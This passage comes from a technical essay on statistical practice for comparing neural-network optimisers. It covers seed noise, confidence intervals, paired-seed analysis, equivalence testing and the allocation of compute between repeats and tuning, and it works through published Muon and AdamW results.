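| 5 | 0.63σ | 1.5s | 2.0σ | 0.6s to 2.9s |
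| 10 | 0.45σ | 0.9s | 1.3σ | 0.7s to 1.8s |

The minimum detectable difference is the true gap that the test detects 80 per cent of the time. It is larger than the smallest significant gap, because a method whose true advantage equals that smallest gap will measure below it in about half of all experiments. With a seed noise of 0.005 in loss, which is typical for a small language model, the minimum detectable difference is 0.015 for three runs per method, 0.010 for five and 0.007 for ten. Many optimiser studies treat gaps of about 0.01 as meaningful, but at this noise level a test with three runs per method will usually miss a gap of that size.

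For larger numbers of runs, a simpler formula gives the n needed to detect a true difference Δ:

$$n \approx \frac{2\,(1.96+0.84)^2\,\sigma^2}{\Delta^2} \approx 15.7\left(\frac{\sigma}{\Delta}\right)^2$$

The 1.96 sets the significance level and the 0.84 sets the 80 per cent chance of detection. With a seed noise of five percentage points, Verma calculates that detecting a five-point gain takes 16 runs per method and a three-point gain takes 44. The number of runs depends only on the ratio of noise to gap, so a loss gap of 0.003 with a noise of 0.005 also takes 44. Verma warns that only seed noise belongs in the formula. The formula assumes σ is known, so it underestimates the runs needed when n is small. For a gap of 2σ it gives four runs, while the t-test needs six.

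The last column of the table is the least comfortable. It comes from the chi-squared distribution, which describes how sample variances scatter:

$$s\sqrt{\frac{n-1}{\chi^2_{0.975}}}\ \le\ \sigma\ \le\ s\sqrt{\frac{n-1}{\chi^2_{0.025}}}$$

If three runs have a standard deviation of 0.003, the true standard deviation could plausibly be anywhere between 0.0016 and 0.019. Estimates from small samples also tend to be too low, on average by 11 per cent with three runs, 6 per cent with five and 3 per cent with ten. Pooling the runs from several configurations helps if the configurations share the same noise. Six sets of three runs give 12 degrees of freedom, which narrows the interval to between 0.7 and 1.7 times the estimate.

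A significant result can still be wrong. In *How Many Random Seeds?*, Colas, Sigaud and Oudeyer (2018) compared a reinforcement-learning algorithm with itself on a simulated running task, using two groups of five seeds. Welch's test gave a p-value of 0.031, which is significant at the 5 per cent level. The p-value is the probability of a gap at least this large when the methods are equal, so such results will sometimes occur by chance.

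Other tests are also limited by having few runs. The bootstrap estimates how much the difference between methods varies by resampling the observed runs many times, but three runs are a poor sample of all the runs that might have happened. In simulations for *A Hitchhiker's Guide to Statistical Comparisons of Reinforcement Learning Algorithms*, Colas, Sigaud and Oudeyer (2019) found that the bootstrap reported far too many false differences unless it had more than about 40 runs, and they advise against using it with fewer than 50. Rank tests compare only the order of the results. Three runs of each method can be ordered in 20 ways, so even when every run of one method beats every run of the other, the two-sided p-value is 2/20, or 0.10, which is too high to be significant at the 5 per cent level.

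### Schedule-free NorMuon, seed by seed

Apte and colleagues published every loss from their seed experiment, in which they trained the 125-million-parameter model on 2.6 billion tokens with three seeds for each of four optimisers. AdamW and NorMuon used a conventional decaying learning rate, but the two SF methods did not. The standard deviations below are recalculated from the individual losses with a divisor of n − 1.

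| Optimiser | Seed 1337 | Seed 1338 | Seed 1339 | Mean | Standard deviation |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| AdamW | 3.354 | 3.348 | 3.348 | 3.3500 | 0.0035 |
| NorMuon | 3.292 | 3.305 | 3.304 | 3.3003 | 0.0072 |
| SF-AdamW | 3.399 | 3.398 | 3.403 | 3.4000 | 0.0026 |
| SF-NorMuon | 3.318 | 3.320 | 3.316 | 3.3180 | 0.0020 |

SF-NorMuon's lead over AdamW is secure. The means differ by 0.032, and Welch's interval runs from 0.025 to 0.039.

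NorMuon's lead over SF-NorMuon is less certain. The gap is 3.3180 − 3.3003 = 0.0177, and its standard error is √(0.0072²/3 + 0.0020²/3) = 0.0043, so the gap is about four standard errors. But almost all the noise comes from NorMuon's three runs, which leaves only 2.3 degrees of freedom and a multiplier of 3.80. The interval is therefore 0.0177 ± 0.0165, or roughly 0.001 to 0.034. NorMuon is probably ahead, but its true lead could be negligible or nearly twice the measured gap.

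Assuming equal noise would narrow the interval to between 0.006 and 0.030. The data don't rule that assumption out, because two equally noisy methods with three runs each would give variances at least this unequal about one time in seven. But the data can't support it either, so Welch's interval is the safer choice. Five runs per method with the same scatter would have reduced the margin of Welch's interval from 0.016 to about 0.009.

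Apte and colleagues draw more confident conclusions from the same figures, because the gaps are several times the standard deviation, which they give as at most 0.006, and the four optimisers finish in the same order on every seed. The first argument compares the gaps with the scatter of single runs, without allowing for how poorly three runs measure that scatter. The consistent order is also weaker evidence than it seems. If two methods are equally good, the same one wins on all three seeds a quarter of the time, and the chance of one winning on every seed falls below 5 per cent only with six seeds. A fixed order of all four methods would be rare if they were all equal, but the wide gaps to the two AdamW versions make most of that order unsurprising.

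The main results come only from seed 1337, on which NorMuon did unusually well. The shortfall of SF-NorMuon, the proposed method, was 0.026 on that seed but 0.015 and 0.012 on the other two, so the main results make SF-NorMuon look worse than the three-seed average does.

Some of the single-run gaps elsewhere are too small to support the general statement that "all reported gaps are several times larger" than the noise. On the longest runs, SF-NorMuon beat SF-AdamW by 0.005, listed in the results table as an 11 per cent saving in steps. It also beat a version of NorMuon with a different learning-rate schedule by 0.008, only slightly more than NorMuon's standard deviation of 0.007. Nobody repeated either comparison with another seed.

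### Sharing seeds between methods

The SF-NorMuon experiment used the same three seeds for every optimiser, which makes another analysis possible. A researcher can subtract the two results seed by seed and calculate an interval from the differences. If a good seed for one method is also a good seed for the other, this luck cancels. With ρ for the correlation between paired results, the variance of the mean difference is

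$$\frac{\sigma^2+\sigma^2-2\rho\sigma^2}{n}=\frac{2\sigma^2(1-\rho)}{n} .$$

A correlation of 0.5 halves the variance, as doubling the number of runs would. A correlation of zero leaves the variance unchanged, and a negative correlation increases it.

Sharma (2025), in *When Does Pairing Seeds Reduce Variance?*, compared tax policies that a program learned in a simulated economy, with and without a universal basic income. Over 22 shared seeds, the correlations between the results with and without the basic income were between 0.68 and 0.99. In one case, pairing made the interval for the effect on income per head ten times narrower. Sharma suggests that each seed led the program towards the same kind of tax system whether or not the program could pay a basic income.

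With two different optimisers, chance is less likely to affect both results in the same way, because their different updates soon make the runs diverge. Some correlation may remain if both methods are trained on the same texts in the same order, but it has to be measured. For NorMuon and SF-NorMuon, the correlation across the three seeds is 0.07.

Pairing also has a drawback at small n that the variance formula leaves out. Three pairs give only two degrees of freedom, so the multiplier rises from 2.78 to 4.30. For equally noisy methods, a paired interval is typically narrower only if the correlation exceeds about 0.58 with three seeds, 0.31 with five or 0.14 with ten. The paired interval for NorMuon's lead over SF-NorMuon, −0.001 to 0.036, includes zero, while Welch's interval just excludes it, so whether the gap counts as significant depends on the test.

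*Muon-C* (2026) is a more extreme case. It compares a version of Muon adapted to convolutional networks with a plainer use of Muon, and scores the generated images by FID, where lower is better. On three shared seeds, the adapted version scored 3.588, 3.540 and 3.681, and the plainer one scored 3.908, 3.894 and 3.761. The adapted version did better on every seed, by 0.25 on average. But the third seed gave the adapted version its worst score and the plainer one its best, and the correlation between the two sets of scores is −0.91. Welch's interval for the improvement is 0.08 to 0.43, and the paired interval is −0.12 to 0.62.

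That correlation is probably an accident. Three pairs of unrelated results give a correlation above 0.9 or below −0.9 about 29 per cent of the time, so three seeds can't show whether pairing helps. It is sensible to choose the analysis before seeing the results. With three seeds, that will usually mean Welch's interval, unless earlier experiments have shown a strong correlation.

*Optimizers for Diffusion Models* (2026) pairs runs by seed, using three seeds, and calls a difference from AdamW "resolved" when it exceeds two standard errors. With two degrees of freedom, the 5 per cent threshold is 4.30 standard errors, and equally good methods will differ by more than two standard errors 18 per cent of the time. If the six comparisons on each task were independent, the chance of at least one false difference would be about 70 per cent, though the real figure will differ because all six use the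 same AdamW runs. The largest differences exceed both thresholds, with Muon's reaching 26 standard errors on one text dataset. Two others, at 2.2 and 2.4 standard errors, have p-values of 0.16 and 0.14, and the paper describes them as marginal.

### When the runs find no difference

A result that isn't significant may mean that two methods are equally good or that the experiment was too small. *Procedural Adversarial Learning* (2026) compared its method with four baselines in one noisy test environment and found no significant difference with five seeds. With fifteen seeds, the difference from every baseline was significant at p < 0.002, so five had been too few. In a simulation based on the original scatter, where the baselines' worst-case scores were 1.5 times the new method's, a test detected the difference 33 per cent of the time with five seeds, 69 per cent with ten and 84 per cent with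 fifteen.

The wording of results often hides this uncertainty. *LoopTitan* says two models "match" when their difference is below two standard errors. For single AdamW runs, that limit is 3.7 thousandths of a bit per byte, and when the measured gap is just under it, the true gap could be about 7 thousandths. Verma retracted a claim that a compressed 4-bit set-up lost no quality compared with the usual 16-bit one, because the claim rested on a single seed.

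Evidence that two methods are nearly equal has to come from the width of the interval. Hu, Zhang and colleagues (2026) used the interval this way in *Do Orthogonality Constraints Help Language-Model Training Beyond Sphere Optimization?* They tested whether language models train better when the rows of each weight matrix must stay at right angles to one another. They divided the rows into blocks of size d and imposed the constraint only within each block. At d = 1 every block is a single row, so no angles are constrained and the method only separates each row's direction from its length. This makes d = 1 a fair control for larger blocks.

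A model with 360 million parameters was trained with three seeds at each of three training lengths. The table gives the change in validation loss from d = 1 to d = 8, in thousandths, with intervals paired by seed. A negative change would be an improvement.

| Training tokens | Mean change | 95% interval | Largest improvement the interval allows |
|---|---|---|---|
| 14.4 billion | +0.8 | −4.9 to 6.5 | 4.9 |
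| 28.8 billion | +0.9 | −2.3 to 4.0 | 2.3 |
| 55.4 billion | +1.1 | −0.3 to 2.5 | 0.3 |

None of the three differences is significant, but they support different conclusions. On the shortest runs, d = 8 could still be better by up to 0.0049, and d = 1 would need about 6 per cent more training steps to make up that difference. On the longest runs, d = 8 could be better by at most 0.0003. Hu and colleagues claim that the constraint brings no gain, so they test this by reporting the largest gain the data still allow.

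Pairing also widened the interval for the shortest runs, because the losses for d = 1 and d = 8 moved in opposite directions, with a correlation of −0.99. Welch's interval would have been −2.1 to 3.8. The interval for the longest runs may be narrow partly by luck, because its three differences happened to lie close together. If the noise is the same at all three lengths, pooling it gives a limit of 1.1 thousandths for the longest runs instead of 0.3. Either limit is small next to the improvement of 13 to 18 thousandths that d = 1 made over a well-tuned Muon.

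On the longest runs, all three seeds did worse with d = 8, but the interval includes zero. Hu and colleagues therefore do not claim that d = 8 is harmful, which is more cautious than the reading of seed order in the SF-NorMuon experiment. The harm from d = 32 is clearer. The loss rose by 0.0052, 0.0051 and 0.0037 at the three run lengths, and every interval excludes zero. However, Hu and colleagues made six such comparisons. Correcting for that raises the threshold for a paired test on three seeds from 4.3 to 10.9 standard errors, and the result for the shortest runs no longer passes.

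A formal equivalence test requires a margin, the largest difference that would not matter in practice. Two methods count as equivalent if the 90 per cent interval for their difference lies entirely within that margin on both sides of zero. The interval is 90 per cent rather than 95 because the procedure consists of two one-sided tests at 5 per cent each. With a margin of 2.5 thousandths, d = 8 counts as equivalent to d = 1 on the longest runs, where the interval is 0.1 to 2.1 thousandths, but not on the shortest, where it is −3.1 to 4.7. The margin must be chosen before the interval is seen, because afterwards anybody can pick one wide enough to contain it.

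### Runs that fail

Means and intervals describe only the runs that finish. Some runs diverge, meaning that the loss rises sharply and never recovers. A method that diverges in one run out of ten may be unusable at large scale, however good its average is.

If the true failure rate is p, the chance that n runs all succeed is (1 − p)ⁿ. Setting this to 5 per cent gives the highest rate that n clean runs leave plausible:

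$$p_{\max}=1-0.05^{1/n}$$

If none of ten runs fails, the true failure rate could still be as high as 26 per cent, at 95 per cent confidence. The upper limit is 45 per cent after five runs without a failure and 63 per cent after three. Bringing it below 5 per cent takes 59 such runs. A method that diverges in one run out of ten will complete three runs without diverging 73 per cent of the time.

Comparing the failure rates of two methods is harder still. With ten runs each, if one method never fails, the other must fail at least five times for the difference to be significant at the 5 per cent level under Fisher's exact test, the standard test for small counts. With three runs each, the p-value is 0.10 even if one method fails every time and the other never does.

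One configuration in the orthogonality study, with blocks of 1,024 rows in a 1.3-billion-parameter model, diverged on one of three seeds. The 95 per cent interval for its failure rate runs from about 1 to 91 per cent. Hu and colleagues note that the loss they report for it is based only on the two seeds that converged. Without such a note, averaging only the runs that converged would make an unstable method look better than it is.

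They also trained image generators and found that AdamW and d = 1 occasionally diverged late in training if the network lacked a particular normalisation step, while some versions with larger blocks never did. The comparison used five seeds, and five runs without a divergence are weak evidence on their own that a configuration is stable. The evidence is stronger here because those larger blocks limit the size of the numbers that the missing step would otherwise control, and because putting the step back removed the divergences.

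### Error bars without a label

Papers often report a mean with a "±" or an error bar without saying what it shows. It may be the standard deviation of the runs, the standard error of their mean or a 95 per cent interval for that mean. With three runs, the 95 per cent interval bar is 4.3 times as long as the standard error bar. The table also gives the p-value when the bars of two methods just touch, assuming three runs each and equal noise.

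| What the bar shows | Length on each side | p-value when two bars just touch |
|---|---|---|
| Standard error | 0.58s | 0.23 |
| Standard deviation | 1.00s | 0.07 |
| 95% interval for the mean | 2.48s | 0.004 |

A gap between two error bars can therefore mean very little or a lot. *The State-Prediction Separation Hypothesis* (2026), which compares designs for language models, avoids this ambiguity by stating that its bars are 95 per cent intervals from three seeds and giving the multiplier, 4.30. A reader who mistook them for standard deviations would think the runs were two and a half times as noisy as they were.

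Even when a paper labels a figure as a standard deviation, it can be unclear which formula was used. The SF-NorMuon results give NorMuon's standard deviation as 0.006, but the usual formula, which divides by n − 1, gives 0.0072 for the three losses. The published value fits only a version that divides by n, which gives a result 18 per cent smaller for three runs. *Muon-C* divides by n − 1. Readers can check this when a paper includes the individual results, which take up little space for three seeds.

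If a paper neither labels its error bars nor gives the individual results, the cautious reading is that the bars are standard errors, since that implies the most noise. With three runs per method and bars of similar length, a gap then has to be about four times the length of one side of a bar to be significant. A gap that large is also significant under the other two readings. Whether a smaller gap is significant depends on what the bars show.

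## How run counts are chosen when compute is limited

Ten repeats give a narrower interval than three, but the extra runs take compute that could have gone to tuning, to another dataset or to a larger model. Suppose a comparison covers O optimisers and D datasets, with K tuning trials and n repeats for each optimiser on each dataset. If every run costs c, the total is

$$\text{cost} = O \times D \times (K + n) \times c .$$

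Comparing two optimisers on four datasets takes 200 runs if each optimiser gets 20 tuning trials and five repeats on each dataset. Using ten repeats instead of five would add 40 runs, a fifth dataset would add 50, or a third optimiser would add 100. A researcher limited to 200 runs could keep the same optimisers and datasets and increase the repeats to fifteen by cutting the tuning trials to ten.

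Researchers can save compute by reusing old results for the baseline optimiser. Schneider and colleagues included stored results for SGD, SGD with momentum and Adam in DEEPOBS so that researchers could use their compute for repeats instead. Reusing a baseline halves the compute needed to compare two methods, but it works only if the new runs use the same setup as the old ones. A different tuning procedure requires new baselines, and a different GPU model or library version can also change the results.

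### Fifteen optimisers in 53,760 runs

Schmidt and colleagues compared fifteen popular optimisers on eight DEEPOBS problems. They ran each optimiser with four learning-rate schedules: a constant rate, a smooth decay, a decay that restarts several times, and a rise followed by a long flat stretch and a fall. That makes 15 × 8 × 4 = 480 combinations.

Each combination had four tuning budgets. The first allowed no tuning, so the optimiser ran with its default values. The others allowed 25, 50 and 75 trials with randomly chosen hyperparameters. The last 25 trials of the largest budget searched a narrower range, just wide enough to include the best fifth of the first 50. Every trial used one seed, and the best setting from each budget was then run with ten seeds.

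The 53,760 runs come to 112 per combination. Tuning accounts for 75 of these if the smaller budgets reuse the first 25 and 50 trials of the largest. The other 37 are consistent with ten runs of the default setting plus nine new runs of each of the three winning settings, which had already run once during tuning. If this reconstruction is right, tuning took 36,000 runs, or two thirds of the total.

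One run with Adam took less than a minute on an artificial quadratic function, but five and a half hours on a network that predicts the next character in *War and Peace*. One run on each of the eight problems takes about 14.4 hours on a Tesla K80, an old GPU, and three of the problems take up 13 of those hours. If the other optimisers were about as fast as Adam, the benchmark took roughly 97,000 GPU-hours. Dropping the three slow problems would have cut that by 90 per cent, but would have left only the quadratic function and four small networks.

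Tuning with ten seeds per trial would have taken about 365,000 runs, nearly seven times as many as tuning with one seed. Schmidt and colleagues also argued for one seed because ordinary users tune this way. An optimiser so unstable that every trial needs ten seeds is impractical for users too, and a benchmark should give it a lower score, which averaging over the ten final repeats does.

Schmidt and colleagues illustrate such instability with SGD on a small network. Accuracy improves as the learning rate rises, up to a range where some seeds train well and others diverge. A search with one seed can pick a rate from that range, even though a slightly lower rate would do equally well and be stable. In the benchmark itself, only 59 of the final runs across the three tuned budgets diverged, less than half a per cent. Of these, 56 used SGD or one of two older adaptive methods, AdaGrad and Adadelta,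 and none used a constant learning rate.

The argument is convincing for unstable optimisers, but chance can also affect how well a stable one is tuned. Schmidt and colleagues tested this by retuning Adadelta and RMSProp (a forerunner of Adam) with new seeds. The final results shifted, as they also did when Bouthillier and colleagues repeated their searches. Such shifts can change the ranking on a single problem, though they tended to average out across all eight problems.

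No optimiser was best on every problem. Adam remained a strong choice, and the newer methods did not consistently beat it. NAG, a variant of momentum, often did better than Adam on image classification, and RMSProp did best on character prediction. Trying several optimisers at their default settings and keeping the best worked about as well as tuning one of them. For example, the better of untuned Adam and untuned AdaBound, a related method, generally performed within the range of the tuned optimisers, except on two problems that involved training image generators. With a constant learning rate, 50 tuning trials improved on the default settings by a median of 3.4 per cent, but individual results varied widely.

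Schmidt and colleagues warned that the field was "in danger of being drowned by noise", because results varied about as much between optimisers as they did when one optimiser was retuned or run with new seeds. Their 2021 evidence comes from small problems, includes no transformers (the type of network behind current language models) and predates Muon, so it can't show whether Muon beats AdamW on a language model.

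### Another dataset or more repeats

Repeats reduce only the seed noise. A new optimiser may also help more on one dataset than on another, and no number of repeats on the first dataset will show this. Let τ be the standard deviation of the true gain across datasets. With n runs per method, seed noise adds a variance of 2σ²/n to the measured gain on each dataset. If the datasets are independent examples of the problems that the claim is about, the average gain over T of them has a variance of

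$$\frac{\tau^2 + 2\sigma^2/n}{T} .$$

Adding repeats shrinks only the second term, so the standard error on a single dataset can't fall below τ. Adding datasets shrinks both terms.

*Synthetic Pre-pretraining Survives Scale, but Not as a Grammatical Prior* provides a worked example, although it compares a short warm-up on artificial sequences, rather than a new optimiser, with a baseline. At 3 billion parameters, the warm-up raised the average benchmark score by 1.3, 1.8, 1.9 and 0.0 points on four mixtures of training texts. These gains have a standard deviation of 0.86. On the third mixture, Marin, three seeds gave gains of 1.9, 1.9 and 1.7, a standard deviation of only 0.12. Removing this seed noise from the 0.86 leaves τ, the standard deviation between mixtures, at about 0.85.

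A normal run took about 1,136 GPU-hours and the warm-up another 56.5, so each comparison with one seed used about 2,330 GPU-hours. The table applies the formula to four possible designs.

| Design | Standard error of the average gain | GPU-hours |
|---|---|---|
| One mixture, 3 seeds | 0.85 | 7,000 |
| One mixture, 13 seeds | 0.85 | 30,300 |
| Two mixtures, 3 seeds each | 0.60 | 14,000 |
| Four mixtures, 1 seed each | 0.43 | 9,300 |

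Ten further seeds would have used 23,300 GPU-hours and barely improved the estimate of the average gain. A second mixture would have cut the standard error by 30 per cent with less than a third of that compute. The noise estimate comes from only three seeds, so the true noise could be six times larger. Even then, the second mixture would bring the standard error down to 0.44, against 0.50 for the ten further seeds. More seeds on Marin also could not have shown that the gain vanishes on another mixture.

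When seed noise is large compared with τ, extra repeats can help more than another dataset. After three repeats on one dataset, adding a second dataset helps more than ten further repeats only if τ is above about 0.6σ. If the claim concerns a single dataset, τ doesn't matter and only repeats help. Averaging gains across datasets also requires a common scale, which is awkward when results are measured as loss on one dataset and accuracy on another.

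Two datasets are also too few to estimate τ. With two, a 95 per cent interval based on the scatter between datasets extends 12.7 standard errors either side of the estimate, compared with 2.8 with five datasets.

A new dataset usually needs its own tuning, which makes it more expensive than in this example. Comparing two methods on T datasets takes 2T(K + n) runs. For a fixed total, the variance is smallest when (τ² + 2σ²/n)(K + n) is smallest, which happens at

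$$n = \frac{\sigma}{\tau}\sqrt{2K} .$$

The best number of repeats per dataset rises with the number of tuning trials. If σ and τ are equal, it is about six with 20 trials and about twelve with 75. With no tuning, the formula gives zero, which in practice means one run per method on as many datasets as possible. Schmidt and colleagues used ten repeats after up to 75 trials, which would be the best number if σ were about 0.8τ.

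### Tuning trials or more seeds

The formula takes the number of tuning trials as given, but running more trials leaves less compute for repeats. *JumpStart Your Policy Learning with Lessons from 160,000 Training Runs* (Omi, Bae and colleagues, 2026) measured how much scores vary across hyperparameters and how much across seeds in offline policy learning, where a program learns from recorded examples how to control a robot or play a video game. The paper compared learning algorithms, so its figures may not apply to optimisers.

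The study covered ten algorithms and 114 datasets and took nearly a million GPU-hours. Most algorithm-dataset pairs had 200 tuning trials. In 92 per cent of 731 pairs, the score varied more across hyperparameters than across seeds. Excluding outlying settings lowered this to 83 per cent.

Those percentages describe the whole search, including many settings that nobody would choose. Among the best quarter of settings, scores varied about as much between settings as between seeds. Tuning therefore matters a great deal for avoiding bad settings, but a single run does not reliably show which good setting is best.

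In the robot-control and navigation tasks, most of the improvement came within the first 25 to 50 search trials. The ranking of the algorithms took longer to settle, so a search can find a good setting for every method before it is clear which method is best. In the video games, the ranking settled sooner, after 10 to 25 trials, while the best scores kept rising. Omi and colleagues suggest 25 to 50 trials as a practical compromise. They also warn that more seeds "cannot compensate for an inadequately explored search space". In one of their comparisons, two algorithms swapped ranks once both were tuned, and repeating the original settings would only have confirmed the original order.

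Tuning trials can also partly replace repeated runs. Omi and colleagues scored each algorithm by the average of its best quarter of trials, then checked the resulting ranking against separate runs with five seeds. Those runs used the setting at the 95th percentile of the search rather than the best one. The two rankings agreed closely, with rank correlations of 0.94 and 0.83 on two summary measures, where 1 means identical order. Scoring algorithms from tuning trials saves compute, but it measures performance across a range of good settings, not at the one setting a user would pick.

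The same runs show how much a ranking depends on the choice of datasets. Omi and colleagues drew thousands of random subsets from the 57 robot-control and navigation datasets and compared each subset's winner with the overall winner. A different algorithm came first on both summary measures in 25 per cent of subsets with ten datasets, 15 per cent with 20 and about 10 per cent with 25. These rates probably understate the problem, because every subset is part of the full collection, and winners on new datasets would match the overall winner less often.

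### One large run and repeats at a small size

Researchers who can train a large language model only once per method can still measure seed noise on a smaller model or a shorter run, as in the seed experiment for SF-NorMuon.

Li, Fan and Li (2026) used a small model for this purpose in *Variance-Adaptive Muon*. They proposed two versions of Muon, Muon-NSR and Muon-VS, which estimate how noisy each gradient entry is and give noisy entries less weight before Muon's matrix step. They trained seven models with each method and added several kinds of extra runs. The table gives Muon-VS's lead in final validation loss in the main runs.

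| Model | Lead over Muon | Lead over NorMuon | Extra runs |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama, 130 million | 0.0133 | 0.0049 | eight seeds for six methods |
| Llama, 210 million | 0.0086 | 0.0033 | same seed, new methods only |
| Llama, 300 million | 0.0166 | 0.0096 | none |
| Llama, 720 million | 0.0070 | 0.0028 | same seed, new methods only |
| Llama, 1.2 billion | 0.0135 | 0.0044 | second sample of training text |
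| GPT-2, 125 million | 0.0123 | 0.0128 | same seed, new methods only |
| GPT-2, 355 million | 0.0140 | 0.0137 | same seed, new methods only |

The published step times show why eight seeds were used for the smallest Llama model. At 20 tokens per parameter, one run of that model takes about 1.6 hours on eight GPUs, while a run of the 1.2-billion-parameter model takes about 67 hours. All 48 small runs together take about 76 hours, little more than one large run.

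Those 48 runs are enough to answer the question well for the 130-million-parameter model. Muon-VS beat Muon by an average of 0.0145, with a 95 per cent interval of 0.011 to 0.018. The two new methods differed by only 0.0001, so there is no reason to prefer either. Pooling the scatter of all six methods gives a seed noise of 0.0037. With that much noise, the difference between two single runs must be at least about 0.0104 to be significant.

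Applying this threshold to the other models is risky because seed noise differs between set-ups. If it does apply, the lead over Muon is significant in five of the seven comparisons and the lead over NorMuon in two. At 1.2 billion parameters, the lead over Muon is 0.0135, which would not be significant if the noise were more than 30 per cent higher than at 130 million.

The seven comparisons are stronger evidence together than separately. The leads over Muon average 0.0122, with a standard deviation of 0.0033. Seed noise alone would produce a standard deviation of about 0.0052 if the 130-million estimate held for every model, so there is no sign that the true gain varies between models. This means τ in the formula above is close to zero, and seven single comparisons are about as informative as seven repeats. The 95 per cent interval for the average lead is 0.009 to 0.015 over Muon and 0.003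 to 0.012 over NorMuon. However, Li and colleagues did not tune NorMuon separately, and more runs at the same settings would not show how much of its deficit comes from that.

The reruns with the same seed measure only software noise, because the initial weights and data order stay the same. Li and colleagues therefore describe them as a check on repeatability, not on robustness to the seed. The eight pairs of results differ by 0.0001 to 0.0029, which corresponds to a standard deviation of about 0.0009, a quarter of the seed noise at 130 million parameters. A reader who mistook this figure for seed noise would count far too many differences as real.

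Even this small amount of noise changed one ranking. At 720 million parameters, Muon-NSR first beat Muon-VS by 0.0013, then lost to it by 0.0018 in the rerun. Muon-NSR's lead over NorMuon shrank from 0.0041 to 0.0012. All the reruns still beat the baselines, but Li and colleagues did not rerun the baselines, whose results may also have been unusually good or bad by chance.

The extra runs could also have been used more efficiently. Both new methods are compared with the same Muon run, so random variation in that run affects both comparisons. One more Muon run with a new seed would have reduced the variance of each comparison by a quarter. Getting the same reduction by repeating the new methods would have taken two more runs, one for each method.

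At 1.2 billion parameters, Li and colleagues trained Muon and both new methods again on a different sample from the same collection of texts. Muon-VS reached Muon's final loss 1.36 times as fast, compared with 1.33 times in the first experiment. This is a better check than the reruns because it includes the baseline and changes the training data. But it is only a second comparison, and a new sample from the same collection can't show whether the gain holds on a different kind of text.

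The study of artificial warm-up sequences used more compute and repeated one comparison at 3 billion parameters. Each of the three seeds changed both the initial weights and the data order, so the spread between runs reflects seed noise at that size. The baseline's average score was 54.3, 54.0 and 54.5, which makes a gain of 1.7 to 1.9 hard to explain by luck. But the repeats covered only one mixture and runs of 21 billion tokens. The runs of 100 billion tokens and the 7-billion-parameter model had no repeats.

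*Synthetic Pre-pretraining Survives Scale, but Not as a Grammatical Prior* reports gains of 0.5, 0.3, 0.4 and 1.0 points at four stages of training at 7 billion parameters. The small scatter between seeds at 3 billion parameters is a poor guide to the noise in these figures, because each gain at 3 billion was an average over six checkpoints. Within a single run on Marin, the gain had a standard deviation of about 0.5 across checkpoints. Three of the four gains at 7 billion parameters are no larger than that, and all four come from the same pair of runs.

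## How the learning-rate grid can decide the winner

Repeated runs show how well an optimiser performs with its chosen hyperparameters. If the learning-rate grid contained no good value for that optimiser, every run will underperform by about the same amount. A worse optimiser can then win, however many seeds the comparison uses.

### Building a grid

Doubling the learning rate from 0.001 to 0.002 matters about as much as doubling it from 0.01 to 0.02, so researchers usually space the grid by a constant factor. They also have to decide what range the grid covers, and what to do if the best value is the smallest or largest one they tried.

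*Delving into Muon and Beyond* (2026) searches for a learning rate in two stages. For AdamW, it first tries five rates from 0.00001 to 0.1, each ten times the last, to find the right order of magnitude. It then tries a finer grid around the best rate, with roughly ten candidates per optimiser, and stops once the chosen rate beats both its neighbours.

In *The Marginal Value of Adaptive Gradient Methods in Machine Learning* (2017), Wilson, Roelofs and colleagues started with five learning rates and extended the grid whenever the best one lay at an end. If 2 had won on a grid of 0.125, 0.25, 0.5, 1 and 2, they would have tried 4, and then 8 if 4 was better. Without such a rule, a winner at the top of the grid shows only that the best rate is probably at least that high. The rule gives extra trials to methods whose grids started in the wrong place, but this does less harm than leaving them badly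 tuned.

A learning-rate grid that suits one dataset may not suit another. *When Does Muon Actually Win?* (2026) compares Muon with AdamW on two language models and two image tasks. The selected AdamW rate was 0.001 for the smaller language model and 0.0003 for the other three cases. The selected Muon rate was 0.01 in all four, but the best weight decay for its matrices ranged from 0.05 to 0.45. These values were fixed before the five confirmation seeds ran.

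### What a coarse grid costs

Near its minimum, the final loss is roughly a parabola in the logarithm of the learning rate α:

$$L(\alpha) = L^* + c\,\bigl(\log_2(\alpha/\alpha^*)\bigr)^2$$

Here α* is the best rate, L* is the loss at that rate, and c is the loss added when the rate is off by a factor of two. A value of c = 0.01 is realistic for a small language model. For AdamW with 130 million parameters, Wen and colleagues list losses of 3.550, 3.529 and 3.538 at rates of 0.004, 0.008 and 0.016. A parabola through these points has c = 0.015. With two or four times as much training data, c is about 0.011.

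If each rate on the grid is r times the last, the best rate is at most half a step, or ½ log₂ r doublings, from the nearest grid value. The grid error is therefore at most c(log₂ r)²/4. If the best rate is equally likely to lie anywhere between two grid values, the average error is a third of this maximum. The table uses c = 0.01.

| Factor between rates | Largest distance from the best rate, in doublings | Largest error in loss | Average error in loss |
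|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 1.66 | 0.028 | 0.009 |
| 4 | 1.00 | 0.010 | 0.003 |
| 2 | 0.50 | 0.0025 | 0.0008 |
| 1.41 | 0.25 | 0.0006 | 0.0002 |

With a seed noise of 0.003, the largest error on a factor-of-ten grid is nine times the noise, while on a factor-of-two grid it is slightly smaller than the noise.

A coarse grid can even make one of two equivalent optimisers look better. Suppose somebody multiplies every AdamW update by 3.16, the square root of ten, and presents the result as a new method. It does exactly what AdamW does, but at a learning rate 3.16 times lower, so if AdamW's best rate is 0.001, the new method's is 0.00032. A grid of 0.0001, 0.001 and 0.01 includes AdamW's best rate, but the new method's is midway between two grid points on a log scale, so AdamW wins by 0.028.

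More repeats won't correct this. Let e_A and e_B be the grid errors of two methods. The measured gap between them has

$$\text{mean} = (L^*_B - L^*_A) + (e_B - e_A), \qquad \text{variance} = \frac{2\sigma^2}{n},$$

and the number of runs n appears only in the variance. With a seed noise of 0.003, the false gap of 0.028 is 6.5 standard errors with one run per method and 21 with ten. Extra repeats just make the wrong conclusion look more certain. On a factor-of-two grid, the largest false gap of 0.0025 is 0.6 standard errors with one run per method and 1.9 with ten, so even this grid becomes too coarse if the number of repeats is large enough.

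Published learning-rate sweeps show errors of this size. *Optimizer-Induced Mode Connectivity* (2026) lists Muon's loss on enwik8, a collection of Wikipedia text, at 13 rates. The best rate on a factor-of-ten grid would have been 0.01, with a loss of 2.991, but the loss at 0.03 was 2.956. For AdamW on another text dataset, WikiText-103, the best rate on the same grid would have been 0.001, but the loss at 0.003 was 0.020 lower.

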